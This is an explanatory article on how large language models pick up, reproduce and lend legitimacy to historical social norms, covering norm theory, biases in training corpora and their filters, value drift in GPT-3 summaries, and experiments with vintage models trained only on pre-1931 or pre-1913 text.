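# How large language models reproduce and legitimise historical social norms

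## Social norms, default answers and legitimacy

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, including books, newspapers, websites and official documents. The people who wrote those texts also recorded, mostly without meaning to, what they considered normal and proper, such as who goes out to work, what counts as a family and which way of speaking is good English. A program that predicts such text well picks up many of these assumptions along with the grammar.

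Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether language models reproduce old social norms, and whether people accept a norm more readily when a model repeats it. After the first stage of training, developers deliberately change a model's answers to fit what they and their raters consider good today. A model may therefore pass on the norms of the past, those of the institutions that build it, or both.

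### From a body of text to one answer

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable next time. Training thus lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. This average does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or descriptions from prejudices. If writers usually follow "the surgeon" with "he", the model's error falls when it assigns "he" a higher probability.

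A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add preference training. People, or another AI model following written instructions, compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. The developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable, which brings the judges' idea of a good answer into the model.

Each time somebody uses the model, decoding turns its probabilities into one text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring Value Biases* that at temperature zero the model always selects the most probable token. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. Sampling in proportion to those probabilities produces "she" about three times in ten, but decoding at temperature zero never produces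 it, even though the probabilities are the same.

A default response is the one a model gives when the user specifies no perspective, group, period or style. If a user asks "What is marriage?" rather than asking for a Victorian clergyman's view of it, training and decoding determine the answer's perspective. Some assumptions are hard to avoid, and many are useful. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, give the example of inferring that "Ludwig" is human, male and Western. Such guesses are often correct, but they disadvantage the people they do not fit.

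### What makes a rule a social norm

Most people brush their teeth in the morning, and they would go on doing so if they learned that nobody else did. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, uses this habit to show that a widespread regularity need not be a social norm. On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

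- **Empirical expectations:** each of them believes that enough other people follow the rule.
- **Normative expectations:** each of them believes that enough other people expect her to follow it. Some people need the further belief that others may punish or reward them, by anything from gossip to ostracism.

The preference to conform is conditional, so a person who stopped believing that others followed the rule, or that they expected her to follow it, would no longer want to conform. A norm can also exist when few people follow it, if many would do so once they held both beliefs.

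Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which interests partly conflict. Her standard case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, but a player who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, as long as the two expectations hold. Bicchieri classes driving on the right as a convention because it needs no such change of preference, since every driver already wants to do what the others do.

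Neither condition requires anyone to approve of the rule. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it because each believes that the others think she ought to. Each may then take the others' compliance as proof that they believe in the rule. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In a study from the early 1970s that she cites, every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A collection of texts can mislead in the same way, because it records what people were willing to write down, and public support for a norm can outlast private belief in it.

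Psychologists also separate descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people think one ought to do. The two can differ. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of cheating, which is common even though few people consider it permissible. Ordinary sentences often leave unclear which kind of norm is meant. "People don't do that here" can be a report, a warning or both, and a model that learns from the sentence gets no label indicating which.

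Regularity alone does not make a model's answers norms in Bicchieri's sense. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, count a pattern as normative only if a community maintains it through its members' reactions to one another. They allow for an "emulated regularity", which was maintained elsewhere, and the term suits a model that repeats a rule people once enforced. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, also deny that statistical regularity amounts to normativity, but they set out conditions under which a model's wording could become a norm among its users.

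### Why "normal" does not mean "average"

A model that repeats people's judgments of what is normal may also be recommending something, because people do not use "normal" to mean only "usual". The psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe found this in *Normality* (2016). In their first study, 92 online participants considered 20 everyday quantities. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal.

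| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Books read a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |

The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities (70%), when about a third would be expected by chance. The last two rows of the table are among the exceptions. The researchers picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the 70% describes their list and not everyday life in general.

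A later experiment tested cause and effect with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars of various lengths, each graded for how well it worked in hunting, and Bear and Knobe varied which length earned the best grade. People asked to produce a "normal" stagnar shifted its length towards the best-graded one, but people asked to produce an "average" stagnar did not, so a faulty memory of the average cannot explain the result. Judgments of typical examples showed the same mixture. Participants rated a sweet, story-telling grandmother who knits as more prototypical than one who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy, although they considered the grumpy one more average.

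Calling something normal is therefore partly a way of commending it, and a writer can do this without noticing. The texts that a model learns from already mix description with approval in this way. Sivaprasad and colleagues report a similar effect in GPT-4, whose answers tended to drift from the average towards the ideal.

### A question from 1936

In 1936 the Gallup Poll asked Americans whether a married woman should earn money if she had a husband capable of supporting her. Eighteen per cent said yes and a large majority said no, but sources differ on the size of that majority. *Gallups galore* (1993), a selection of polls in the history magazine The Palimpsest, reprints a figure of 82% from the published Gallup volumes. Gallup's website gives 72%, along with a longer version of the question that specifies money earned "in business or industry". Excluding people without an opinion does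 not explain the difference, because it would raise the 18% to 20%.

Opinion later reversed, with approval reaching 55% in 1969 and 81% in 1998, according to Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*, and 88% in October 2025, according to YouGov. The Depression-era figure needs careful interpretation because, as George Gallup himself pointed out, women would have competed with men for scarce jobs at the time. PBS's *Women at Work* recounts that people often saw a wife who worked while her husband had a job as taking the place of another family's breadwinner. Some respondents may have been thinking more about how to ration jobs than about how wives should behave.

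That conflict of interest makes the case fit Bicchieri's idea of a social norm, because a second wage helped the household that earned it and other households could resent it. The poll measured what people themselves thought right, so it is good evidence of an injunctive norm. It does not prove that both of Bicchieri's conditions held, because nobody asked respondents what they believed their neighbours did or expected. Still, a wife who looked for work against the views of a majority that large had reason to expect disapproval.

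Writers of the period seldom needed to state the norm. In 1928 The Womans Press, the publishing house of the Young Women's Christian Associations in the United States, brought out a book with chapters called "The Working Wife and Her Husband", "What Happens to the Home?" and "The Double Salary—Is It a Necessity?". These titles present a wife's wage as something that needs explaining, and no chapter title does the same for a husband's. They don't forbid anything, however, and someone who rejected the norm could have written them.

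A model trained on thousands of such pages could learn the pattern even if the sentence "a married woman should not earn money" never appeared in its training data. It could learn that "working wife" is a common phrase and "working husband" a rare one, that worries about the home and the children tend to follow a mention of a wife's job, and that a story about an engaged typist often continues with her resignation. These examples illustrate the mechanism and are not measured results.

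The phrase "working wife" also illustrates what linguists call an unmarked case, the kind of person or thing people assume when nothing is specified. Departures from it get their own name, as in "a female surgeon". In the poll question, the unmarked case is a husband who earns, and the question is whether his wife may earn as well. Such assumptions change over time. Weidinger and colleagues note that English speakers once referred to an unspecified doctor or lawyer as "he", and now use "he", "she" or "they".

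### How an arrangement comes to seem right

Legitimation is the process by which people come to accept an arrangement as right or natural. In *The Social Construction of Reality*, the sociologists Berger and Luckmann (1966) describe it as explaining and justifying an institution to people who did not take part in creating it. They stress the explaining, since a rule against marrying within the clan can bind a person only if he knows what a clan is and that he belongs to one. They describe four levels of legitimation, and arguments about working wives illustrate each of them.

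At the lowest level, vocabulary itself justifies a norm. A child who learns the word "cousin" also learns how to behave towards cousins, and the first answer to "Why?" is that this is how things are done. "Working wife" and "breadwinner" are terms of this kind. Proverbs and maxims form the second level. In 1969, some of those who still disapproved told Gallup that "a woman's place is in the home." The third level consists of explicit theories, which specialists often maintain. Other respondents blamed juvenile delinquency on mothers who worked, a popular version of such a theory. At the fourth level, people fit the norm into a picture of the whole world, for instance by holding that God or nature made women for the household.

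Language models bear most directly on the lowest level of legitimation. A default response can support a social arrangement without defending it, simply by using words that presuppose it. Berger and Luckmann mention an extreme form, in which a group's name for itself is also its word for "human".

In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1977), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word *doxa* for the part of a social order so familiar that its members do not see it as one possibility among others. He wrote that such an order "goes without saying because it comes without saying", a phrase Gheorghiu (2012) used as the title of a thesis on his work. On this view, an arrangement is most secure while nobody defends it, and people begin to defend it openly once somebody has questioned it. By 1936 a pollster could already ask a yes-or-no question about the employment of wives. The expectation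 that husbands should earn was closer to *doxa*, since the question presupposed it.

Both theories concern legitimacy as acceptance, meaning whether people in fact regard an arrangement as right. Philosophers also ask about legitimacy as justification, meaning whether good reasons support the arrangement. Acceptance does not establish justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), many norms are harmful or inefficient, including discriminatory norms against women and minorities, and neither unpopularity nor heavy social cost is enough to end a norm. Majority support therefore did not make the exclusion of wives from paid work just in 1936, nor is the 88% support in 2025 what makes their employment just. A model that repeats either view may make it more accepted without making it better justified.

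### Early accounts of norms in language models

Researchers applied these ideas to language models in 2021. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender and colleagues, pointed out that phrases such as "women doctors" imply that a doctor is otherwise a man. Later that year Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed "exclusionary norms" among 21 risks of language models. They gave the invented example of a user who asks what a family is and a model that answers that it is a man and a woman who marry and have children. This describes many families, but as a definition it leaves out single parents, same-sex couples, unmarried parents and couples without children.

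Weidinger and colleagues argued that because writers express social categories in their language, a model that reproduces the patterns of that language also reproduces the categories. Always choosing the most probable next word can then entrench the most probable view. They also warned of value lock-in, in which a model trained on text from one period may preserve that period's norms as society changes, making those norms harder to change.

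They classed the risk as already observed, but much of their evidence came from related technologies, such as software that forced the name "Max" into "he" or "she" and face-recognition tools that allowed for only two genders. Their explanation, which predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, also goes directly from the training text to decoding, whereas developers of current chat models add preference training between the two.

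In 2022, the sociologist Massimo Airoldi drew more directly on Bourdieu's work when he proposed a "machine habitus". Bourdieu used *habitus* to mean the lasting habits of perception and conduct that people acquire by growing up in a particular place in society. Liapis and Panagopoulos summarise Airoldi's idea as follows: algorithms that learn from socially structured data reproduce that structure, and their outputs in turn shape users' dispositions. They associate the idea mainly with systems that sort, rank and recommend existing items. A language model composes new sentences, so it can reproduce an old norm in wording that no earlier author used.

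## How the training text carries norms into a model

A language model learns old norms from its training text, though it can express them in sentences nobody has written before. That text is a small and uneven selection of what people have said and written. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) argues that a huge corpus is not necessarily diverse. Some people have no internet access, harassment drives others off the sites that developers collect from, and filters then remove some of what marginalised groups do write. The paper argues that each step gives more weight to viewpoints that were already dominant. Later audits support much of this argument, but they also found filters that have the opposite effect.

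### Who wrote, and what survived

Most speech is never written down. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, point out that many languages have no official spelling or writing system, so their speakers' norms enter a corpus mostly through text in other languages, if at all.

Publishing narrows the selection further, giving more weight to certain assumptions about who matters in public life before anyone builds a corpus. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) reviews the sources that developers of early models treated as good writing. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. The ten people mentioned most often on English Wikipedia were seven US presidents, two major figures in Christianity and the British queen, who was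 the only woman.

A text must also exist in digital form, so older writing is available only if somebody kept a copy and somebody scanned it. Most web text is much more recent. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents that Google researchers extracted from a 2019 copy of the web. In a large sample of its pages, 92% had addresses that the Internet Archive first recorded between 2011 and 2019. By this measure, a Victorian novel posted online in 2015 counts as a text from 2015. Even so, a norm from the 1930s probably reaches such a corpus less through original documents than through later writing in which people repeat, remember or attack it.

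### What a web crawl collects

C4 and many other corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of the C4 pages they sampled were hosted in the United States. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many website owners rent space on foreign computers, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap.

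*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined how the owners of 10.3 million English-language websites describe themselves. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, and most of those with an identifiable location were American or British. A web crawl therefore contains a lot of text that businesses and institutions consider presentable.

Web pages also mention some groups of people far more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of several samples from an August 2024 web crawl. Western men accounted for 67% of the mentions, Western women for 17%, men from formerly colonised countries or minorities for 12%, and women from those groups for 4%. Part of the imbalance may come from the method, which identified people by matching names to Wikidata, a public database that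 lists more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners.

### What the filters remove

A raw web crawl is full of computer code, repeated legal notices, spam and pornography, which developers filter out. For GPT-3, announced in 2020, OpenAI trained a program to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The program then scored each new page by how closely it resembled the approved sources.

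Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. In practice, the filter's measure of "quality" favoured formal, impersonal writing about public affairs. The scores did not track how factually reliable news sources were or whether works had won literary prizes.

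Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters and found similar patterns. When a filter modelled on Wikipedia removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed about 20% of those by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". Other results did not show a simple preference for privileged groups. The filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

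The builders of C4 tried to filter out offensive text by deleting every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of a sample of deleted pages were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage, and pages in minority dialects. It kept pages that assumed a couple meant a husband and a wife, unless they contained a listed word.

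Stranisci and Hardmeier applied both types of filter to their recent crawl samples. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Classifier for toxic language | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
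| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word list removed women's mentions almost twice as often as men's, which fits Bender's argument. But the quality filters removed far more text, and they removed men's mentions more often than women's. The strictest quality filter would raise women's share of all mentions from about 21% to about 25%. The effect of filtering on women's share therefore depends on which filter a developer chooses.

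*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit of such filters, examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list had flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men, and 77% of those mentioning transgender people compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the set contained only flagged sentences, these rates do not measure how likely the list is to remove an ordinary sentence about a woman. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged material, but the researchers had deliberately filled that sample with cases on which the filters disagreed.

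Outsiders cannot run the same tests on most leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found ten that described no method of removing harmful text before training, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

Selecting the training text can also work against old norms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that its Dutch-first corpus draws mostly on curated and moderated sources, partly because Reddit and unfiltered crawls can contain many "outdated opinions". Such a corpus gives more weight to what present-day editors and moderators accept.

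### The weight of English

English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people. According to Smart and colleagues, it made up about 45% of web content and 93% of GPT-3's training data. Multilingual corpora can be just as lopsided. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese. That is 4.5 million English tokens for every Javanese one, although Javanese has tens of millions of speakers. A model trained on this mixture learns from far more American than Javanese descriptions of weddings, job interviews and polite refusals.

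Language filters can also exclude English-language sites from the training text. Lucy and colleagues found that one common language-detection program was 2.4 times as likely to remove English-language sites from Eastern Asia as those from Northern Europe. Foreign names and product names caused errors in such programs, and some pages mixed English with another language.

### Learning a rule that nobody states

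Phrases such as "working wife" can teach a model a norm that no text states, and so can omissions. A corpus might contain thousands of wedding reports from local newspapers, most of which describe the bride's dress and give the groom's occupation. A few use the phrase "same-sex wedding", but none uses "opposite-sex wedding", and none explains why the bride takes the groom's surname. A model that predicts these reports well will assign high probability to mentions of a dress after "the bride" and a job after "the groom", and it will seldom give a reason for the change of name.

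In experiments, some small language models treated men as the default. The model in *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) predicted "he" by default and switched to "she" only after strong evidence that the text was about a woman. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in its training text. In *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021), models that judged whether one sentence follows from another tended to treat "person" as implying a man but not a woman.

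A default learned in training can even override the prompt. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), researchers started a story with "the nurse and his partner", which makes the nurse a man. In a few continuations, the nurse still became a woman who had once treated her future husband.

Manners can spread in the same way. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) analyses a 2023 conversation between a journalist and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When the chatbot refused to reveal its code name, it apologised and gave a reason, as polite English speakers do. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had picked up cultural conventions from people's use of language. The exchange is weaker evidence that the model learned them in pretraining, because Microsoft had also adjusted and instructed the chatbot before releasing it.

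It is hard to trace a particular association in a model to its training text. Dodge and colleagues found that a model built on C4 associated the word "Jewish" with positive answers more often than it did "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's New York Times articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources affects which associations a model could learn. However, the researchers did not retrain the model on different text, and they do not claim to have shown that the corpus caused the model's associations.

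### Why text is not a census

Reporting bias is the tendency of writers to omit the obvious and record the unusual. People rarely write that grass is green, and plane crashes get far more space in the news than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes these examples from Gordon and Van Durme, who described the problem in 2013.

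*The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what is obvious, to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The paper checked this against large text collections and found that writers mention a colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several.

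Reporting bias overrepresents people who break a prevailing norm, because writers find little to report about those who follow it. A newspaper archive with many articles about working wives could come from a town where wives usually worked or from one where a working wife caused a scandal. The number of articles does not show which, although their wording may still show what the writers expected of wives. Text is therefore often better evidence of injunctive norms than of behaviour.

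Larger models can correct some of the distortion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work found that small models exaggerated reporting bias, but the very large models in this study overcame much of it. A banana's colour is an easy case because some children's book or encyclopedia states it.

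Ordinary behaviour is harder to learn from text. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models were better at telling possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones, because writers describe both likely and unlikely events but almost never impossible ones. More data of the same kind may not help. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues this about models trained on captioned images, because people seldom mention in captions where objects are or what is absent.

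### GPT-3 as a historical artefact

Between June and October 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-3 that had undergone little of the later training that shapes a chatbot's answers. That version no longer exists. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) treats its outputs as a historical record of what training text alone does to a model's values.

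The researchers came from several countries and chose laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differed from those of most Americans. They asked GPT-3 to summarise short excerpts, usually six times in English and more in other languages. They together judged whether each summary preserved the values of the original, and compared the changes with opinion data such as the World Values Survey, which covers more than 120 countries.

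| Source text | Summaries | Summaries that kept the values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 20 | 6 |
| French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

"The Ghost in the Machine Has an American Accent" concludes that GPT-3 often replaced the values of a text with American ones when summarising it. An Australian law calls gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety, but one summary warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and told readers to lobby their representatives against the bill. In another case, Angela Merkel's appeal to help refugees became a call to limit immigration. The paper suggests that a UN convention fared better because authors from many countries had negotiated its wording.

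The evidence that GPT-3 changed the texts' values is stronger than the evidence that it made them American. Calls to limit immigration were common in Germany in 2015, and French politicians also argue about secularism and Islam. In the World Values Survey, most US respondents leaned against abortion, yet GPT-3 usually preserved the UN text's support for reproductive choice. The team also counted a UNESCO text on AI and the environment as stable, although several of the printed summaries present AI favourably as a tool against climate change and omit the duties the text places on AI's makers. The team ran each text only a few times and chose examples to illustrate changes, and OpenAI kept altering the model during the tests.

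Johnson and colleagues did not test any later models. They offer their results as a baseline for checking whether newer training methods remove such tendencies or merely hide them.

### Is a model a mirror of society?

A language model's prejudices usually have human sources, but its training text is a selective record of society. Publishers, crawlers and filters have selected the text, and its writers left out much of what everyone took for granted. People often compare a model to a mirror, which leaves out this selection. Johnson and colleagues prefer to compare bias to the vantage point of a photograph, because every photograph has one.

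A corpus also contains society's disagreements about norms, with sermons on the duties of wives alongside feminist essays, satires and court rulings. Critics have to describe a norm to attack it, so their writing makes its wording more frequent in the corpus. The passage by de Beauvoir, for example, mocks the man who wants a woman to resist him intelligently and then give in. One of GPT-3's summaries turned this criticism into dating advice that expresses a version of the norm: "Women are not attracted to men who are too nice."

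Which voice a pretrained model returns depends first on the prompt. An ideal predictor would weigh the kinds of text that could contain the prompt:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(kind of text | prompt) × *p*(answer | kind of text, prompt)

Suppose a corpus has 80 pages of household advice for every 20 feminist essays, and the phrase "a woman's place" occurs in 1% of the advice pages and 10% of the essays. Every 100 texts then include 0.8 advice pages and 2 essays with the phrase, so someone who types it would get a continuation in the style of an essay about 71% of the time, even though advice pages are four times as common. A prompt about removing stains would get a continuation in the style of the advice pages. A model can therefore reproduce criticism of a norm when the prompt resembles the language of critics, but a plain question that raises no dispute tends to produce text that takes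 the norm for granted.

The prompt must also contain enough clues to show whether a sentence states a norm or ridicules it. A reader who sees de Beauvoir's name on the cover expects irony, but a short excerpt may give no sign of it. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on an open multilingual model, notes that large crawls usually do not preserve a record of who wrote each item. Without that information, a model has to infer the writer's intent from the words alone.

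The most common pattern in the training text does not always become the model's default. In the 2019 experiment on pronouns, the default "he" was also the more frequent form, but when the same researchers tested singular and plural verbs, the model defaulted to the rarer form. In a finished chatbot, preference training and decoding then change how likely each pattern is to appear.

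## What models trained only on old text say

A present-day chatbot is poor evidence of what old texts contribute to a model, because its training data mixes them with later writing about them and its developers have since changed how it answers. Several research teams have therefore built vintage models, which are trained from scratch only on text published before a chosen date. If such a model treats a working wife as odd, and no later text slipped into its training data, it cannot have learned this from a modern historian or a period drama.

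### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they knew of at its release in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its training data is 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is 1931 because works from before that year are in the public domain in the United States.

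The team also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The team publishes both models under the name talkie-lm and offers the twin for controlled comparisons. The two models come close to an experiment in which the same model is trained on different text, which Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 lacked.

For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. For each question, they checked whether a model gave the highest probability to the answer from the period text or to a wrong or anachronistic alternative. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the period answer ranked highest.

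| Type of question | talkie-1930 | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a missing phrase or sentence | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Passages written for a particular context | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Facts and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

The training corpus clearly changes which answers a model rates as probable, but the scores do not separate outlook from writing style. Underwood and colleagues point out that some models trained on modern text do worse than random guessing on the longer answers, because they assign a higher probability to modern sentences regardless of content.

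The training text of talkie and its twin differs in quality as well as date. All of talkie's sources were on paper, and software that converts scanned pages to text makes many errors. In the developers' tests, models learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from versions typed by people, or 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. The twin does better on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on basic language and number tasks.

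A Polish project shows the effect of the corpus from both directions. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, collected 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly issues of periodicals, and trained three small models on them. He then measured how strongly a model expects a given word:

surprise = −log₂ *p*(word | the sentence so far) ÷ length of the word in bytes

Kocur's largest model scored 0.89 bits per byte (lower is better) on period terms such as those for a horse cab or a governess. Bielik, a modern Polish model with over four times as many parameters, scored 1.39. On later terms such as "smartphone", Kocur's model scored 3.95 and Bielik 1.26. Each model predicted the vocabulary of its own period better than the other did, a reversal that a difference in overall quality would not produce.

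When asked about something outside its period, Kocur's model answers a different question. Asked when Poland joined the European Union, it gave 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. It said the Berlin Wall collapsed in 1896 and killed a crown prince. A vintage model asked about a modern arrangement, such as a civil partnership, may likewise assess the closest equivalent in its training text instead.

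### How the present gets back in

Some later history got into Talkie's training data. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters referred to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and named some of his laws, and the final version also contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but some can get through because a library catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes.

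Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two such leaks to their probable sources. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. An early version still described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was a volume of the Journal of the House of Representatives that the catalogue dated to 1789, the year the series began.

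Such failures seem rare. Luo and colleagues tested chat versions of both models on more than a thousand events from after their cutoffs. Even by a lenient standard, talkie's answers showed knowledge of only 0.9% of these events, and TypewriterLM's of 0.6% or less. But by the same standard, talkie's answers showed knowledge of 53% of events from before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM's of about 20%. Because the models also miss many earlier events, a low score on later ones does not prove that the corpus contains no text from after the cutoff.

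Dating is even harder in classical Chinese, because digital collections often give only a title and at most a dynasty. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty (502–557). Liu then used a modern AI model to sort the books by date and trained a new 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 of them. A later audit still found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

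These checks look for facts, names and dates. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into their model, and that this is hard to detect because someone has to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them. Filtering for keywords such as "Hitler" or "penicillin" would not catch a paragraph that treats a wife's career as normal.

Modern ideas can also enter a model after pretraining, when developers teach it to converse. Ordinary chat examples would have given talkie modern knowledge and a modern idea of how an assistant should behave, so Levine and colleagues made its first questions and answers from old reference works, including *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859), *The New Century Standard Letter-Writer* (1900), cookbooks and encyclopedias. These sources avoid modern manners but are not neutral, because etiquette manuals are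 written to state injunctive norms. The chat version may therefore give rules of conduct more readily than one would expect from the newspapers and patents in its corpus.

For the next stage, the team did use a modern judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate how well talkie's answers followed instructions. Training raised the average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites. Levine and colleagues accept that a modern judge inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and hope to use vintage models as judges in future. The lists made the judge's influence easy to see, but a slight softening of talkie's opinions about servants or foreigners would be much harder to notice.

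Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern wording out of TypewriterLM's answers. Every word in a training answer had to come from the old passage it was based on, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". In fifteen of the training dialogues, the answers are word-for-word speeches from the British Parliament of 1853 to 1864. All the members were men, so these dialogues train the model to answer in the voice of male politicians.

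### Women, minorities and rank

Developers of vintage models have published far more about dates and vocabulary than about their models' output on women, minorities or social rank. Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview" and may offend modern readers, but they include no examples of its output on these subjects. Liu's paper has one sentence on them, which states that Lüshi-1840 reproduces views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that are offensive today. Its corpus leans towards official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scripture, so any views on rank it has learned are probably those of officials, scholars and monks. Neither paper measures how often such views appear in its model's output.

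Kocur prompted his models with "Kwestya żydowska w Galicyi", meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", a region then under Austrian rule. The middle-sized model, with 107 million parameters, continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest, with 349 million, imitated a statistical report with invented figures that gave the province 82,000 Jews in total but 700,000 foreign Jews.

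These outputs show that the models learned antisemitic writing well enough to continue it, but not how readily they produce it, because the opening phrase presents Jews as a problem to be solved and so makes text like that of people who saw them that way more likely. When Kocur used a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the largest model generated announcements of a birth and an art exhibition.

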